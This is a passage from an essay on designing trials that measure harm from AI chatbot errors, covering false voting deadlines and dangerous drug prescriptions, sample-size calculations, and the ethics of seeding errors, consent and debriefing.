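The thresholds for access are set so that AI would cause about 1,000 serious problems per million uses. With a rise of two percentage points, 20,000 more people in a million would think they could vote later than they can. If one in 20 of them put off voting until it was too late, 1,000 would lose their vote. For drugs, a rise of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more dangerous prescriptions per million, although pharmacists would catch some. Someone who values these losses differently would need different thresholds. The threshold for a false answer is the access threshold divided by the assumed share of answers that are false, so it would change if an audit found a different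 error rate.

Suppose 10% of people using ordinary sources think a deadline is later than it is. If AI access either made no difference or raised that share by four percentage points, a trial with about 4,200 people per group would have at least an 80% chance of giving a clear result. If a false answer raised the share from 10% to 50%, 70 people per group would be enough to detect the effect.

The drug trial would be far larger. If 1% of ordinary prescriptions were dangerous, it would need about 170,000 prescriptions per group to get a clear result when access had either no effect or an effect twice the threshold. It would also have to allow for similarities among prescriptions from the same doctor. Agweyu and colleagues enlarged their sample by half to allow for such similarities, and doing the same here would require about 256,000 prescriptions per group. Only a large hospital system or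 pharmacy chain could run this trial, but it would already have a computer record of every dose.

The two comparisons might give opposite results. For example, false deadlines might mislead a third of the voters who receive them, even though voters with chatbots are better informed on average than voters without them. Developers would still have good reason to correct the deadlines.

### Giving people false information

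Seeding errors means deceiving participants, because fully warning them would ruin the experiment. Lyell and colleagues got informed consent, told the students that alerts were sometimes wrong and should always be checked, and debriefed everyone. But they described the alerts as highly accurate, when half of the cases with alerts had incorrect ones. Such deception is easier to defend when the patients are imaginary, because the worst result for a student is embarrassment.

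Researchers should plant errors, such as wrong drug doses, only in simulations, because an error planted in a real patient's record would endanger someone who never agreed to the experiment. Studies in clinics should rely on errors the AI makes on its own. Agweyu and colleagues worked with real patients and added no errors. Patients consented after hearing that the clinic might use AI, officers could ignore its advice, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

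For the same reason, nobody should give real voters a false deadline before an election. Researchers could instead use an imaginary state or a past election. In a study of natural errors, researchers who see that a participant has received a false deadline should correct it while there is still time to vote. They then can't observe whether the error would have kept that person from voting, so evidence on lost votes would have to come from an audit after the election.

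Children need more protection because they are less able to judge what they are agreeing to. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots that sometimes gave deliberately false answers. These appeared when an automatic grader gave a low rating to a student's instructions to the chatbot, and stopped when the instructions improved. The students couldn't turn this feature off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on. The researchers argue that students have to encounter mistakes to learn about hallucination, but the students who wrote the weakest instructions probably saw the most falsehoods and may also have been the least able to recognise them.

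Debriefing should identify each false statement and give the correct one, as Costello and colleagues did in their experiments on conspiracy theories. A general notice that some answers were wrong could leave a participant believing the false ones and doubting the true ones. Researchers should also test participants after the debriefing to find out whether it worked. If an audit of real decisions finds that someone lost a benefit because of an invented fact, the researchers should make sure that the person can have the decision reviewed. The Social Security Administration used its judges' new decisions only for analysis and left the original ones in place.
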